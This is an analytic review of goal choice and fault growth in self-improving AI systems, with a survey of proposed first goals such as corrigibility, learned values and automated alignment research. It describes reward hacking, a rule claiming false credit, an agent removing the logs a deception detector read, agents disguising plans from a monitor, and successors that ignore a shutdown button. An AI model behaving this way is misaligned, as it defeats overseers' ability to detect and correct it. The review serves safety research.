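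An AI system told to build a faster version of itself would probably meet several of these conditions at once. Its own program would be large, and it might be able to edit the code that measures its speed. The makers could remove many of the easiest shortcuts by moving the timer and the held-out tests to a machine the system cannot reach. They would have less control over how hard it became to find real improvements. The first few might be easy to find, but after that, exploiting a flaw in the test could produce a bigger gain than any remaining improvement to the program.

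## Do faults in the first goal grow over rounds of self-improvement?

Most tests so far end after one task, but a self-improving system would go through many rounds. One prediction is that a fault in the score would grow over those rounds, because selection favours versions that exploit it and their successors inherit this behaviour. The opposite prediction is that the fault would shrink, because better versions can do more of the real work and have less need to exploit it.

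### When each prediction holds

A simple model of selection allows for both outcomes. Suppose the makers keep a large number of versions and copy each one in proportion to its score. A share p of the versions exploit a flaw in the score, and an exploiting version scores m times as high as an honest one. Each round of copying then multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by m, so after n rounds

odds after n rounds = mⁿ × odds at the start.

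If 1% of the versions exploit the flaw and m is 1.5, their share reaches 37% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. If m is 0.8, because exploiting the flaw takes effort and doesn't raise the score, their share falls to about 0.1% after ten rounds.

So the fault grows if exploiting it raises a version's selection score overall, and shrinks if exploiting it lowers that score. This can also change during a run. While real improvements are easy to find, versions that don't exploit the fault may score higher than those that do, but once those improvements run out, m can rise above 1. The model leaves out new tricks that later versions discover and faults that they repair, and both matter in the cases below.

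### Eurisko's parasitic rule

An early example of a growing fault comes from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. Eurisko searched for new ideas in several fields by applying rules of thumb, and it could write new rules and change old ones. Each rule had a score for its worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery.

One of the new rules rose almost to the highest possible worth, and at first Lenat couldn't tell why. The rule found nothing itself, but when other rules made valuable discoveries, it added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko gave more attention to rules of high worth, so each false credit gave the rule more chances to do this again.

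Eurisko's rules could change the program's own code, including any ordinary safeguard Lenat might add, so he put a small part of the program where they could not change it. This anecdote concerns only one rule and doesn't show how often such rules appeared. But it does show how a fault can reinforce itself when whatever is being scored can edit the scoring records.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI released a self-rewriting system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in 2025. It relies on test results instead of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs before each rewrite. It starts with a coding agent made up of a language model and a harness. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, and that agent edits its own harness while the language model stays the same. The new version then attempts a set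 of programming problems, and the system adds it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent.

The researchers reported that the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes changes that emerged in this line of systems, including better file-editing tools and a step in which the agent reviews proposed changes. These are useful improvements that a human engineer might also make.

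The researchers also tried to use the system to fix a fault in its agents, which sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they had not. The researchers wrote a detector for these false reports and scored new versions with it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 300 works, describes how one version stopped the detector from finding false reports by removing the logging it relied on, while still making them.

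This case is more troubling than Eurisko's because this version could not see the detector. Hiding the detector was not enough, because the agent's own code produced the log that the detector read. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping both the grader and the logs in read-only storage that the agent cannot reach. That would stop an agent from altering a finished log, but an agent that writes its own log could still leave things out. It would be safer for software outside the agent to record which tools it calls.

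Later systems give the improvement process more freedom. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which version to edit based on how well that version's descendants score on a benchmark. If the benchmark has a flaw, a version also gets credit when its descendants exploit that flaw. Another system, Hyperagents, can rewrite the procedure it uses to propose changes to itself.

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted a fault in the benchmark used by Hyperagents. Some tasks involved websites whose security certificates the agent could not verify, and the easy way to finish them was to skip the check. The system wrote a permanent instruction to skip it. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks outside the benchmark. They still did so after more rounds on a clean benchmark, presumably because that benchmark did not penalise the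 instruction.

A first goal of building a faster successor could have the same effect without an attacker. If the tests in the first few rounds reward skipping a safety check, the habit may persist after the makers correct the tests, unless the corrected tests also penalise it.

### AIDE²: an agent that rewrites research agents

The best evidence that a fault can shrink comes from AIDE², a system that Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work for Weco AI, which develops such agents. AIDE² has two loops, one inside the other.

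In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code for a task and tries to improve it. It can see a public score for each attempt. It also has a fixed budget in dollars, which covers both the language model and the computing needed to test its programs. When the money runs out, the agent submits the solution it thinks is best, and separate software scores that solution on private data that the agent has never seen. If there are T tasks with private scores r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent's grade is

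g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T.

In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of the earlier versions and rewrites the harness of the best one so far. The new version goes through the inner loop, and AIDE² keeps it only if it has a higher grade. The tasks cover machine learning, difficult optimisation puzzles and designing harnesses for other agents.

The fixed budget makes this goal similar to "build a faster version of yourself", because a version can only raise its grade by getting better results from the same money. Many of the accepted changes made the agent more economical. The original agent put the full history of its attempts into most of its prompts, while the final one used a short summary. On two of the benchmarks, this made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter by the end of a run.

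The main run took eight days and produced 100 versions, counting the original. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, the last at step 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

The average gain per accepted rewrite was about 0.011. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so luck may have helped some of the seven. They therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

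| Test | Original agent | After five accepted rewrites | After seven | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (average rating) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| Machine learning contests (average percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Machine learning research (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

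The improvement on the original agent is convincing because it appears in all four tests. The lead over the human-built agent is clear only in the programming contests. In both kinds of machine learning test, the lead is roughly equal to or smaller than the margin of error, and the weather test consists of one task that each agent attempted three times.

### Fewer hacks after more rounds

Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking by having agents write fast kernels for graphics chips, a kind of work that AIDE² had not used for selection. Each agent saw only how fast its kernel ran alone. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network and measured the speed again. They counted a kernel as a hack if it ran more than 2% faster than the original when tested alone, but crashed in the training program or lost more than half of its speed-up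 there.

The comparison covered 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. The original agent hacked in 55% of them, the version after five accepted rewrites in 39%, and the final version in 32%. The human-built agent hacked in 39%. The grade didn't measure hacking on kernels, so nobody had selected directly for this decrease.

These percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations, and to 15 for the human-built agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is fairly large, but the final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three combinations, which could easily be chance. The results also overlap, since one kernel can appear in more than one training program.

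The definition follows *SpecBench* in counting honest failures as well as tricks. A lower rate may therefore mean that the later agents write more reliable code, not that they try fewer tricks. The rate also doesn't measure how useful the kernels were, since an agent whose kernels never ran faster, even when tested alone, would have a rate of zero.

### Why the rate may have fallen

The most natural explanation is that agents were selected on their private scores. An agent that raised its public score with a trick gained nothing unless the trick also worked on the private data. In the simple model, m was probably below 1 for many tricks because they used up a limited budget. Looking for solutions that would still work elsewhere gave agents an advantage, and they may have applied the same habits to kernels.

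The rejected rewrites give some support to this. Across three runs, about a quarter of those that were graded beat the best existing version on the public scores but fell short on the private ones. A gate that used the public scores would have accepted all of them. Their gains weren't real, but they needn't have come from cheating, since a version can also do well on public data by luck or by fitting it too closely.

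A more ordinary explanation is a sentence that the final agent included whenever it prompted its language model for code. The sentence stated that private data would decide the score and that robust solutions were better. In other experiments, a well-placed sentence has sharply reduced cheating. Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites caused the fall, but removing this sentence and repeating the kernel test would show how much it contributed.

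The final agent also contained a rule against choosing a solution with a lucky high score. When the researchers replayed the rule on the agent's test runs, it had never changed the agent's choice, so it doesn't explain the results of those runs. They describe the discovered agents as complex and hard to interpret, and can't say which parts improve performance. If a future version of such a system developed a fault, its makers might find the cause just as hard to locate.

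In one task, AIDE² wrote a small patch for the program that scored the private data, and this change deserves more attention than the hacking rates. The patch fixed a bug that made every test fail whenever a single test failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation and did not exploit it.

The repair was legitimate, but it was also likely to raise the agent's grade, so selection on the grade would have favoured it anyway. This makes the repair weaker evidence of good behaviour than it first appears. The patch also suggests that the agent was not fully separated from its score, because its code could affect how the private tests ran, at least in this task. A patch that marked failed tests as passed would have raised the grade even more.

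### How far the result can be stretched

All the hacking rates, and so the published decline, come from the main run. Weco completed two other runs, which accepted two and four rewrites. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that such agents can improve safely, since it uses the human-built agent in production. Nothing suggests that this interest distorted the measurements, but an independent repetition would be valuable.

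The language models did not change either. AIDE² ran every candidate on Gemini 3 Flash and edited only the harness around it. Keeping the model fixed ruled out one of the main ways a fault can grow, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit tests more often. A system that trained its successor's weights on its own high-scoring work would not have this protection.

The main run was also less recursive than the paper's title suggests, because the human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote every new version. The improved agents did not build their own successors, so they had no chance to deliberately pass on a trick or weaken the next version's checks.

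In a separate experiment called the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues made the process more recursive. They let the improved agent from step 47 write the new versions and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point, and the average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent was therefore about as good at improving agents as the human-built one, with no sign that it was better. The published hacking rates do not cover the versions the improved agent produced.

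### A fault that stays the same size

Faults can also persist for many rounds without growing or shrinking, and without any version exploiting the score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that check permissions. Language models repeatedly rewrote the programs, usually to make them use fewer resources, which is close to the goal of building a faster successor.

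The original program checks that a user has permission before every protected action. A typical optimisation is to check once, store the answer, and check again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. This takes less computation, and it passed every test at the start.

The researchers then changed the rules so that one user's permission could depend on another's. Suppose a manager gives an employee access to a file and later loses her own access. The employee's access should end too, but the version number of his token stays the same. The optimised program therefore keeps opening the file for him, while the original program, which checks every time, denies him access.

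Three language models each produced 24 series of programs across two tasks. When a new rule took effect after four rounds of optimisation, 22 of the 24 programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse permitted work, while Qwen3 Coder's were still correct. Every original program also remained correct, so it was possible to follow the new rule. The optimisation had removed work that seemed unnecessary until the rule changed.

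The outcome depended on how the system chose which program to run. If it rewrote the current program and tested the result under the new rule, it quickly repaired unsafe programs. But if it chose from an archive using scores from before the change, the fast, unsafe programs kept their high ranking. Over the six rounds after the change, the system ran an unsafe program in 132 of 432 cases, 22 in every round. The fault persisted without spreading to other series.

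Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with selection software from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. After 60 edits, 22 of 48 series were running unsafe programs, although the archive already held a correct one in every case. In a longer run, the number was still 22 after 100 edits. When the researchers reran the tests to update the old scores under the new rule, none of the 48 series was unsafe on the original tests, and 3 were unsafe on an independent set, down from 25.

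It also mattered which programs the system tested again:

| Tested again under the new rule | Unsafe after ten rounds (of 72) | Unsafe on independent tests (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither program | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program to be edited | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program to be run | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Testing only the program that supplies the next edit made no difference, because the system could keep running an old, unsafe program while writing good successors. Developers who watch the quality of new designs could easily miss this.

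A fault can persist even when the tests detect it. Many systems keep the current program if no new version passes. If the current program fails too, this rule keeps a program known to be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues gave two language models the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 of the 84 attempts, the current program and both proposed replacements failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original program made them all safe.

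The optimisation still helped when these precautions were used. In the study's main experiment, systems that tested every program fully, or returned to an old version that still passed, ended with fully correct programs that needed over 43% fewer resources to run. That figure leaves out the resources used for testing, which could be large for a system with many abilities.

The experiment is a good model of one risk, in which a faster system depends on an assumption that later becomes false. It does not show that selection makes programs progressively less safe. The researchers themselves chose the rule change, so the share of unsafe programs is weak evidence of how often such changes occur in practice.

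### Studies in which the fault grows

Pu and colleagues' survey collects several results in which a fault grows over repeated rounds. It describes each one briefly, and the studies differ widely in what they repeat and measure.

The test used to judge a system can get worse if it changes along with the system. *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026) studied a system that revised both its skills and the measures used to judge them. When the researchers removed the evaluation's fixed reference points, a measure of report quality began to pass almost everything. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), Song and colleagues also found that when models trained on their own work, their reviews became more favourable while the code got worse.

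Sahoo and colleagues (2026) followed a system over a limited series of updates and found that measures of alignment can shift. A shift is not necessarily a steady decline, and we can't tell from a few updates where it would end.

Selecting more strongly on a flawed measure can make results worse even when the measure stays the same. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had a model answer difficult science questions several times and used a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer, to choose one. As the number of answers rose towards 32, accuracy first improved and then declined. The experiment didn't involve repeated self-improvement, but a system that tests more designs in every round is also more likely to find a bad one that scores well on the test it uses to select them.

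A fault can also grow through the training data. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) simulated a service with two groups of users over 500 rounds. The service trained on data from its current users and tried to reduce its average error. The smaller group received worse results, so more of its members left. The next round of training then had less data about them, which made their results worse still. A method that protected the group with the largest error reduced this effect.

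Something similar could happen to a question-answering system if its makers tell it to become faster. Suppose the first successor gives hurried answers to long questions. Users stop asking them, so the next tests, which the makers draw from recent requests, contain fewer long questions. The successor after that can neglect long questions even more without lowering its score. This can happen without any version cheating on the tests, and the accuracy score may improve each time.

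Experiments with generated data found related effects over fewer rounds. In a test by Wyllie and colleagues (2024), differences in accuracy between demographic groups grew over ten generations of models. In another study, a language model's political bias increased over three updates, and more with generated text than with real text. Both support the idea that small faults can accumulate when a system's output becomes its successor's training data.

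### What could explain the split

The clearest difference between these cases is how much control the system had over the score that selected it.

| Case | What the system could see or change | What happened to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | The record of which rule deserved credit | One rule gained almost the highest worth by false claims |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The log that a hidden detector read | One version passed the check and kept the fault |
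| *Who Grades the Grader?* | The measure itself, without fixed reference points | The measure came to pass almost everything |
| AIDE² | Public scores, but not the private data | Hacking fell from 55% to 32% |
| Permission programs | Test results, but not the tests | The same number stayed unsafe until the scores were updated |

In the first three cases, the system could change the score or the information behind it, and the score stopped measuring what the makers cared about. In AIDE², the agent working on a task could not see the private tests, and could not change them except through the gap that the patch revealed. Its behaviour improved. This pattern fits the simple model well, since exploiting a flaw gives an advantage only if it raises the score used for selection.

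Control over the score can't fully explain these faults. The permission programs had no influence on their scores, but the fault remained because the scores were out of date. In the simulated service, the fault grew because bad results changed who was left to be measured. Hidden tests would not have helped in either case unless somebody had also kept them up to date and representative.

AIDE² also didn't keep its score completely secret, because the outer agent saw the grades of all earlier versions, and each grade reveals a little about the private data. The outer agent could therefore learn to design versions that suit those particular tests. This risk was probably small over 99 rewrites, and the results on outside benchmarks suggest it didn't happen, but it could grow over many thousands of rewrites.

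The number of rounds may also matter because useful changes could become rare as a run continues. AIDE² was still finding real improvements when its run ended, so it could still make progress without cheating. Pu and colleagues list systems that went through 15 edits, two cycles of training or 100 rounds of search. These units are hard to compare, and none of the runs is long enough to show what happens once useful changes are rare. The survey concludes that there is little evidence about how systems behave when they revise their own improvement procedure and then use the revised one to improve again.

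To separate some of these explanations, researchers could run AIDE² twice from the same starting agent, selecting on public scores in one run and private scores in the other, and measure the rate of hacking on kernels after each. If the rate rose in the first run and fell in the second, the choice of score would probably be the cause. If it fell in both, greater skill or better prompts would be more plausible causes.

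A first goal of speed makes it harder to copy the arrangement that worked. The makers can hide their tests of accuracy and caution, but the system can time itself. It can therefore aim directly at the part of the score that rewards shortcuts, and only the hidden tests would penalize them. If the makers forgot to test a quality, or tested it only in the first round, nothing would penalize shortcuts that damaged it.

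## What first goals have been proposed instead?

Makers who can't list every quality worth testing could keep the goal of speed and restrict it with a target, a budget or a quantilizer, or they could replace it with one of several first goals that researchers have proposed. Each replacement closes some of the gaps in "build a faster version of yourself", but requires the makers to know or build something before the first run.

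### Self-improvement as a means

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky proposes giving the system a top goal of benefiting people, which he calls Friendliness. The system would do everything else as a means to that goal. Its makers wouldn't have to tell it to improve itself, since greater ability helps with almost any goal, including this one.

A goal of helping people gives the system a reason to pursue speed, which a bare instruction to increase speed does not. A system that pursues speed in order to help people can weigh the millisecond it would save by dropping a safety check against the harm the check prevents. It can also stop when more speed would no longer help anyone.

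Yudkowsky calls it a "subgoal stomp" when a system pursues a lower goal in a way that damages the goal above it. His example is an AI that destroys humanity to get hardware for solving the Riemann hypothesis, which could happen because the AI doesn't look far enough ahead to notice the damage. He suggests a crude warning sign for when the AI should check more carefully, the number of grams of matter a plan would affect. He also expected the makers to see many small mistakes of this kind in the laboratory before a large one. The warning sign would be little use for a faster successor, because deleting a safety check moves almost no matter.

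The AI could also destroy humanity because its makers gave it only the lower goal of producing the proof. They want the proof for some further purpose and need somebody alive to read it, but an AI whose top goal is the proof lacks that context. Yudkowsky calls this choice of goal "sheer gibbering stupidity". The makers of a faster successor make the same mistake if speed becomes the system's final goal, since they want speed only for the work the successor will do. The criticism is weaker for a language model, which has usually learned a good deal about why people want faster software.

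The main objection is that the makers have to define Friendliness. Yudkowsky's quick summary is "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he says he wrote it for people, not for an early AI.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, had already argued that the best way to play chess or rewrite code hardly depends on whether the top goal is kind or hostile. The system would therefore learn a great deal about its lower goals while its top goal stayed simple and brittle, and later versions might give the lower goals priority. A system that spent a year speeding itself up would learn thousands of things about speed and perhaps very little about helping people. Yudkowsky asked for a solution built into the system's basic design, because nobody could think of every patch in advance.

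### What people would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to define the top goal without listing human values. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they agreed.

Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposes that an AI should first aim for what people hope to get from a request, even if they ask for the wrong thing. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in Yudkowsky's sense his "volition" is for box B. Makers who ask for a faster successor may be making the same mistake. The proposed goal can also cover questions the makers never thought about.

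Agreement here depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too contradictory or unpredictable, a young AI would call a programmer, suspend its work or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt failed "visibly and safely". This is an advantage over U = −T, which ranks every design however little the makers have thought about it.

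The proposal is hard to use as a first goal because only a very capable system could follow it. Yudkowsky says that only a generally intelligent AI could learn to do the extrapolation, and that trying to write it as an ordinary program would be far beyond hopeless. But makers often want self-improvement because their system isn't that capable yet. They would also struggle to check the answer. Yudkowsky expects some extrapolated wishes to be incomprehensible to the people who supposedly hold them, and a mistake could look just as strange. He would therefore set a much higher standard for acting on such a wish than for heeding it as a warning.

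In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) agrees with critics who doubt that any goal would stay stable through repeated self-improvement. He also argues that it is wrong to create an agent that decides humanity's fate, even if it decides well, because people want to determine their own lives. He thinks it is also wrong to bind an intelligent, self-modifying system to values it cannot change.

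The objection about self-determination has some merit, although Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity had not made up its mind. The objection also conflicts with Cortese's other one, because an AI free to choose its own values could decide people's fate with much less regard for what they wanted.

Cortese would instead have the AI raise human intelligence to match its own before each round of self-improvement. This is meant to keep people from falling further behind with every successor, a problem the other proposals mostly ignore. He admits that software is much easier to change than a brain, and that changing a brain too fast might break someone's sense of being the same person. An AI that could redesign itself in a day might have to wait years for the medicine needed to enhance people. The AI would also write the test of whether people had caught up, so it would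 decide for itself whether it could continue.

### A goal the system has to learn

An agent can also start out uncertain about its goal. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposes an agent that considers many possible utility functions and uses evidence to judge which is right. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar proposal in *Human Compatible* (2019). His machine aims only to satisfy human preferences, but it does not know at first what they are and learns about them mainly from what people do.

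Suppose a system is considering whether to delete the log its makers use to trace mistakes. It thinks there is a 70% chance that they care only about speed, in which case deleting the log is worth 1. There is a 30% chance that they need the log, in which case deleting it is worth −10. Its options are worth:

- delete without asking: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3
- keep the log: 0
- ask, at a cost of 0.1, and delete only if they don't need it: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.6

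A system that is uncertain about its goal asks people what they want. This closes a gap between the stated and intended goals that the agent with U = −T can't notice, because that agent has no doubt about its goal and so no reason to consult anybody. The uncertain system also has a reason to build a successor that keeps learning, as long as it expects further evidence to be worth gathering.

However, it stops asking once it is confident enough, which in this example means more than 99% sure that its makers don't need the log it is about to delete. That is sensible if its confidence is justified. But its makers wrote the rule it uses to infer what they want from their behaviour, and that rule may be wrong. If the rule treats every approval as a considered judgement, a few hurried approvals could convince the system that nobody reads the log. An order to stop would then have little influence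 on the system, because it would think it already knew what its makers wanted.

### Accepting correction

Corrigibility is meant to help when the goal is wrong. In his 2000 message, Yudkowsky had already asked how an AI's makers could get it to let them correct its goals, and how anyone would notice if it was secretly protecting the original ones.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* offers a partial answer: the AI must never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. The rule has no exceptions for a young AI, because an AI that thinks it has found a good exception has more likely made a mistake. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI whose goals have already gone wrong may ignore the rule. The rule is mainly meant to help a well-meaning AI and its programmers work together to keep a later version from going wrong.

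Nate Soares and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky, studied a simpler case in *Corrigibility* (2015). They looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also make sure that any system it builds obeys the button. None of the functions they examined met every requirement.

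One approach compensates the agent for being stopped. Suppose an agent with U = −T expects T to be five seconds if it continues. The makers change its utility function so that a shutdown is also worth −5, and the agent no longer gains by blocking the button or pressing it. But the agent also has to build a successor, and one that checks the button takes 5.001 seconds while one that ignores it takes 5. The compensation makes up for whatever happens after a press, including a successor that keeps running, so the agent loses nothing by building the one that ignores the button, and it saves a millisecond.

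This weakness is especially serious when the first goal is to build a successor. The makers could add a term that rewards passing the button on to successors, but they would then have to define which later systems count as the agent's work, as they would with a budget.

### Rules about changing goals

Some proposals leave the choice of goal open and restrict how it may change. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, describes "metagoals", goals about the system's other goals. One of them tells the system to make each change in its goals smaller than the last. If d measures the distance between two sets of goals, and G(t) is the system's goals at time t, the rule is

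d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)), with c less than 1,

where N is the time between comparisons. If the first change has size 1, the total of all changes can't exceed 1 + c + c² + …, or 1/(1 − c). That is 2 when c is 0.5 and 10 when c is 0.9. The rule therefore addresses gradual drift over many successors, which the instruction to become faster does not mention. Goertzel also proposes a looser version in which goals may keep changing at a moderate pace.

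In practice, he expects random events to keep disturbing the system, so that its goals never quite stop changing. He lists seven ways the argument could fail, one of which is a poor choice of d. By many measures, the goal of answering quickly and keeping a log is very close to the goal of answering quickly, but the makers may care a great deal about whether the log is kept.

A more basic objection is that the rule preserves a bad goal as well as a good one. Goertzel suggests combining metagoals so that a system whose goals go unmet for a long time may change them more freely. A system that always seeks more speed would probably gain that freedom when it ran out of improvements, and its makers could hardly predict what it would pursue next. Goertzel only sketches his proofs and leaves experiments for later.

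*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a signed stack of five goals. From highest to lowest, they are a fixed safety constitution, the agent's founding mission, its owner's goal, its improvement objective and its current task. A lower goal may narrow a higher one but not override it. "Build a faster version of yourself" would sit near the bottom, so the agent could not use it to justify removing a safeguard that the constitution requires. The agent may adopt a new lower goal by itself only if the goal stays within the existing ones, needs no new permissions, has a limit on time or money and a measurable test of success, and can be undone.

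Yang also restricts what a new agent inherits. An agent with two parents starts with at most the permissions that both parents have and the owner approves. If one parent can read files and rent processors and the other can read files and send email, their successor can at most read files. A new agent doesn't inherit passwords or private memories. The shutdown control, the tests and the records stay outside the agent's reach, so stopping a successor doesn't depend on whether its parent passed on a willingness to stop.

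Goertzel rejects this kind of design for AI at or above the human level. Like Omohundro, he expects such a system to work around its fixed parts, and he adds that it might persuade or bribe someone to change them. Yang proposes treating the agent as untrusted and enforcing the limits from outside. That seems the better approach for today's systems, which people can still largely contain. It becomes less convincing as systems get better at finding faults in their containers, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that current agents sometimes find such faults.

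Someone must also write the constitution and decide whether a new goal narrows it. If the constitution requires "adequate records", it is unclear whether a successor that logs one line a day complies. Yang describes the paper as a proposal and reports no implementation. The closest test is the programming study in which one sentence about priorities ended the cheating.

### Alignment research as the first task

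The makers could also ask the system to work on alignment, the problem that worries them. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align much more capable systems. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the project, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, but researchers elsewhere kept working on the idea.

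In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton described in *A3* an agent that reduces safety failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. In April, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether language models could help to align themselves.

The largest of these tests came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and used the resulting score to choose what to try next.

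The score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five tests:

closed = (new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score).

The researchers combined these values with a geometric mean, which is low when a method makes little progress on any one test. Closing 80% of the distance on one test and none on another gives an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data, and another AI system read their code before each run.

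Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each of the ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a held-out test. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Tests with only one measure to improve did not produce a method that generalized, which supports using several measures for any first goal.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and received 30, covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The researchers had up to eight hours each but could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. This comparison overstates the agents'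 advantage because it sets the winners of long searches against the average of single attempts. The agents' best method on deception did only 20% better than the best human one.

The researchers see this as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour.

A monitor found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents tested the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a test in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the study's reported winning methods came from cheating. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic notes that it could rely on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

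A further experiment comes closer to building a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the distance between the early version's safety score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the score on this kind of simulated audit, and the early version had already received some safety training. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

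### Can people trust the first researcher?

The plan seems circular, because it relies on an AI system to help make AI systems trustworthy before anyone knows whether that system is trustworthy itself. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a chain in which the first agent helps to show that the second isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own, the second does the same for the third, and so on. If the first agent has a hidden goal, it could sabotage the research, and the assurances about every later agent would be unreliable.

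The reply is that people can check the work without trusting whoever did it. In Chen and colleagues' study, separate software scored each trained model, and the agents never saw the held-out tests. An untrustworthy agent would still have had to produce a model that did well on those tests. The reply is strong as long as the agent can't influence the tests and the tests measure what matters.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough even if no agent has a hidden goal. People still have to judge whether good behaviour in a test means good behaviour in real use, and they are often bad at it. If developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

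Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a successor is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they are all wrong when it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but here the makers might discover the error only after deploying the successor.

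Chen and colleagues chose faults with established tests partly for this reason. They also point out that safety research may improve more slowly than general ability, because some failures appear only after days of work and are expensive to test for. An agent that is good at finding training methods could presumably use the same skills to make a model faster, and would get results sooner that way.

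### What the makers need before the first run

The proposals place very different demands on the makers:

| First goal or rule | What the makers need before the first run | How close it is today |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit people, and improve only as a means | A definition of benefit that the system can act on | Language models have a usable but imperfect grasp of it |
| Do what people would want on reflection | A system able to work out humanity's considered wishes | Nobody has one |
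| Learn what people want | A reliable rule for inferring wishes from behaviour | Partial methods exist |
| Accept correction | A goal that gives no reason to resist correction and that successors inherit | The 2015 analysis found no complete solution |
| Change goals slowly | A good initial goal and a measure of distance between goals | No test of Goertzel's version |
| Obey a fixed order of goals | A constitution, and tests and controls outside the system | Engineers can build much of it, but Yang's full design is untested |
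| Do alignment research | Good tests, and either a trustworthy system or checks it can't influence | Works for ten well-studied faults |

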